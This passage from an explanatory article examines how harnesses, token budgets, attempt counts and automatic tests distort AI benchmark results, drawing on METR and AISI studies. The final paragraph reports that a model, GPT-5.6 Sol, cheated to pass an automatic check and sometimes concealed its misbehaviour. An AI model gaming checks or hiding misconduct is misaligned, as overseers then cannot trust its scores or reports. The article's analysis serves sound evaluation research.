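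People sometimes repeat scores without naming the harness that produced them. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, says that many people, and TNW itself, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so Astra's lead on that harness was about 55 points instead of 92.

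Sol could also have done better with a different harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described in July how Sol improved when it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. If those settings would also have tripled the 7.8%, the number to compare with Astra's 99.9% would be about 23%. OpenAI looked into the harness because Sol's low scores puzzled its researchers. This is a natural way to find faults, but a team may then improve the conditions for the model it believes in and not investigate a rival's poor score.

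Token budgets create the same problem. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a budget limits how many it can use on a task. AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised success on its cyber tasks by about the same number of percentage points. It also reports that around 8% of these tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% on the cyber ranges when the budget was raised from 10 million to 100 million tokens.

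These gains could easily create a false result in a test of a safety method. Suppose a team trains a model to stop helping with cyberattacks, but the training has no effect. The testers give the original model 100 million tokens per attack and the trained model 10 million, perhaps because they lose patience with it. If each doubling of the budget adds 6 points to the success rate, the tenfold difference would make the training appear to have cut that rate by about 20 points, even though every flag in the record was genuine.

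Giving every model the same budget is fairer but can still distort the comparison, because models differ in how much they gain from extra tokens. The Decoder, summarising AISI's research, reports that newer models gain more than older ones. A low limit can therefore make the difference between old and new models look smaller than it is. For its estimates of progress over time, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task and accepts that this understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks under that limit, and always solved all six without it.

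The Decoder also reports that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and help very little when feedback is missing. On a benchmark of medical questions, all the models stopped improving within the standard budget. When a program can check a task, the agent often can too, so a larger budget lets it keep trying until it succeeds. Outcomes that a program checks may therefore be especially sensitive to unequal effort.

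The number of attempts matters for similar reasons. In AISI's April results for The Last Ones, Mythos Preview had ten attempts with 100 million tokens, while several older models had only five with that budget. A model with a 10% chance of finishing on each attempt would finish at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time, but only 41% of the time in five. Whether a model is the first to finish therefore depends partly on how many attempts each model had. The average number of steps completed is better for comparing models, because more attempts make it more precise without making it higher.

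Researchers compare a new model or method with an older one, called the baseline, and they have little reason to spend weeks making the baseline perform well. Even independent testers often use simple setups. In a study of AI-written code, METR (2026) notes that the scores it used from the research group Epoch AI tend to be lower than those developers report for the same models, plausibly because Epoch's harness is less optimised for high scores. If someone compares a developer's score for its new model with an independent score for an old one, part of the gap may therefore come from the testing setup. These cases show that neglecting a baseline could matter a great deal, but they don't show how often researchers do it.

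### Passed tests and reviewers' verdicts

Even when a check is accurate and the effort is equal, the score may not measure what people care about. METR has examined this twice by asking people to review code that programs had already tested.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects and passed all the tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff reviewed one run for each of 15 tasks and concluded that none of the code was ready for the project to use. Only four of the 15 runs had passed the tests, but the code from one of those four failed to do its main job, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four.

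This study was small, and the reviewers, who were METR staff, knew that an agent had written the code. They also didn't review any human code in the same way, so nobody can tell how strict they were.

The 2026 study fixed most of these problems. Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models and 47 patches written by people, which the projects had already accepted. METR told the maintainers that some patches came from people but not which ones.

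The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. On this scale, the models' maintainer scores averaged 24 points below their test scores. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on 47 human patches. Their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% could have an adjusted score between about 43% and 63%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But the gap does not depend on the adjustment, since it was 35 points in the raw figures.

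The blinding may also have failed. METR acknowledges that AI-written code has recognisable patterns and that the maintainers might have remembered human patches already in their projects. If they guessed the source and held it against the AI patches, the measured gap overstates the real difference. Haverals and Martin found a bias of about 7 points when they told people the true author. A bias that large would explain only part of the gap, though judging code is very different from judging literary style. METR didn't report asking the maintainers to guess who had written each patch, which would have shown how well the blinding worked.

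Other features of the study favoured the AI patches. The maintainers knew that every patch had passed automatic tests, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests. But the human patches had usually gone through rounds of feedback before the projects accepted them, while the models had only one attempt. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code.

The disagreement had a large effect on estimates of what the models could do. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on these problems was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Both estimates are rough because most of the problems take people a similar amount of time, but the difference is too large to dismiss. METR found only weak evidence that the gap was growing, and that evidence disappeared when it included only models that were the best available at their release.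 The study covers models up to late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The maintainers sometimes rejected code because it didn't solve the problem, which means the tests had missed a fault. They also rejected code that worked but was hard to read or ignored the project's conventions. In those cases the passing test result and the rejection could both be correct, just as a patient in PACE could be less tired without walking any farther.

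The gap may be smaller for exploits, because an attacker doesn't need tidy code. But an attacker usually needs to avoid being caught, and a captured flag doesn't show whether the attack would have gone unnoticed. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but says it can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI plans to add defenders to future ranges, which would make them a better test of whether an attack would work against a defended network.

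### Goals that no program can state

Designers can't always improve a check in this way. METR gives the example of software documentation. A program can confirm that the documentation exists, but it can't easily check whether a newcomer would understand it. It is also hard for a program to check whether an answer to a dangerous request is harmful. Replacing the judge with a program that searches for certain words would make the score more objective, but the score would then measure the presence of those words instead of harm.

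Relying only on what programs can check may also give a misleading measure of progress. Developers increasingly train models by rewarding them for passing automatic checks. METR suggests that models may therefore improve faster on tasks with such checks than on other work, so benchmark scores could rise more than usefulness does. OpenAI reached a similar view after its first audit. It argued that the approach used in GDPval, where experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade whole solutions, is expensive but increasingly necessary.

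Judged outcomes can also reveal what a check has missed. When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, the automatic score alone would have shown a pass. METR had to look at how the model had obtained its answers to find the cheating, and also reported that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. Designers can add a check for a trick only after someone has noticed it.
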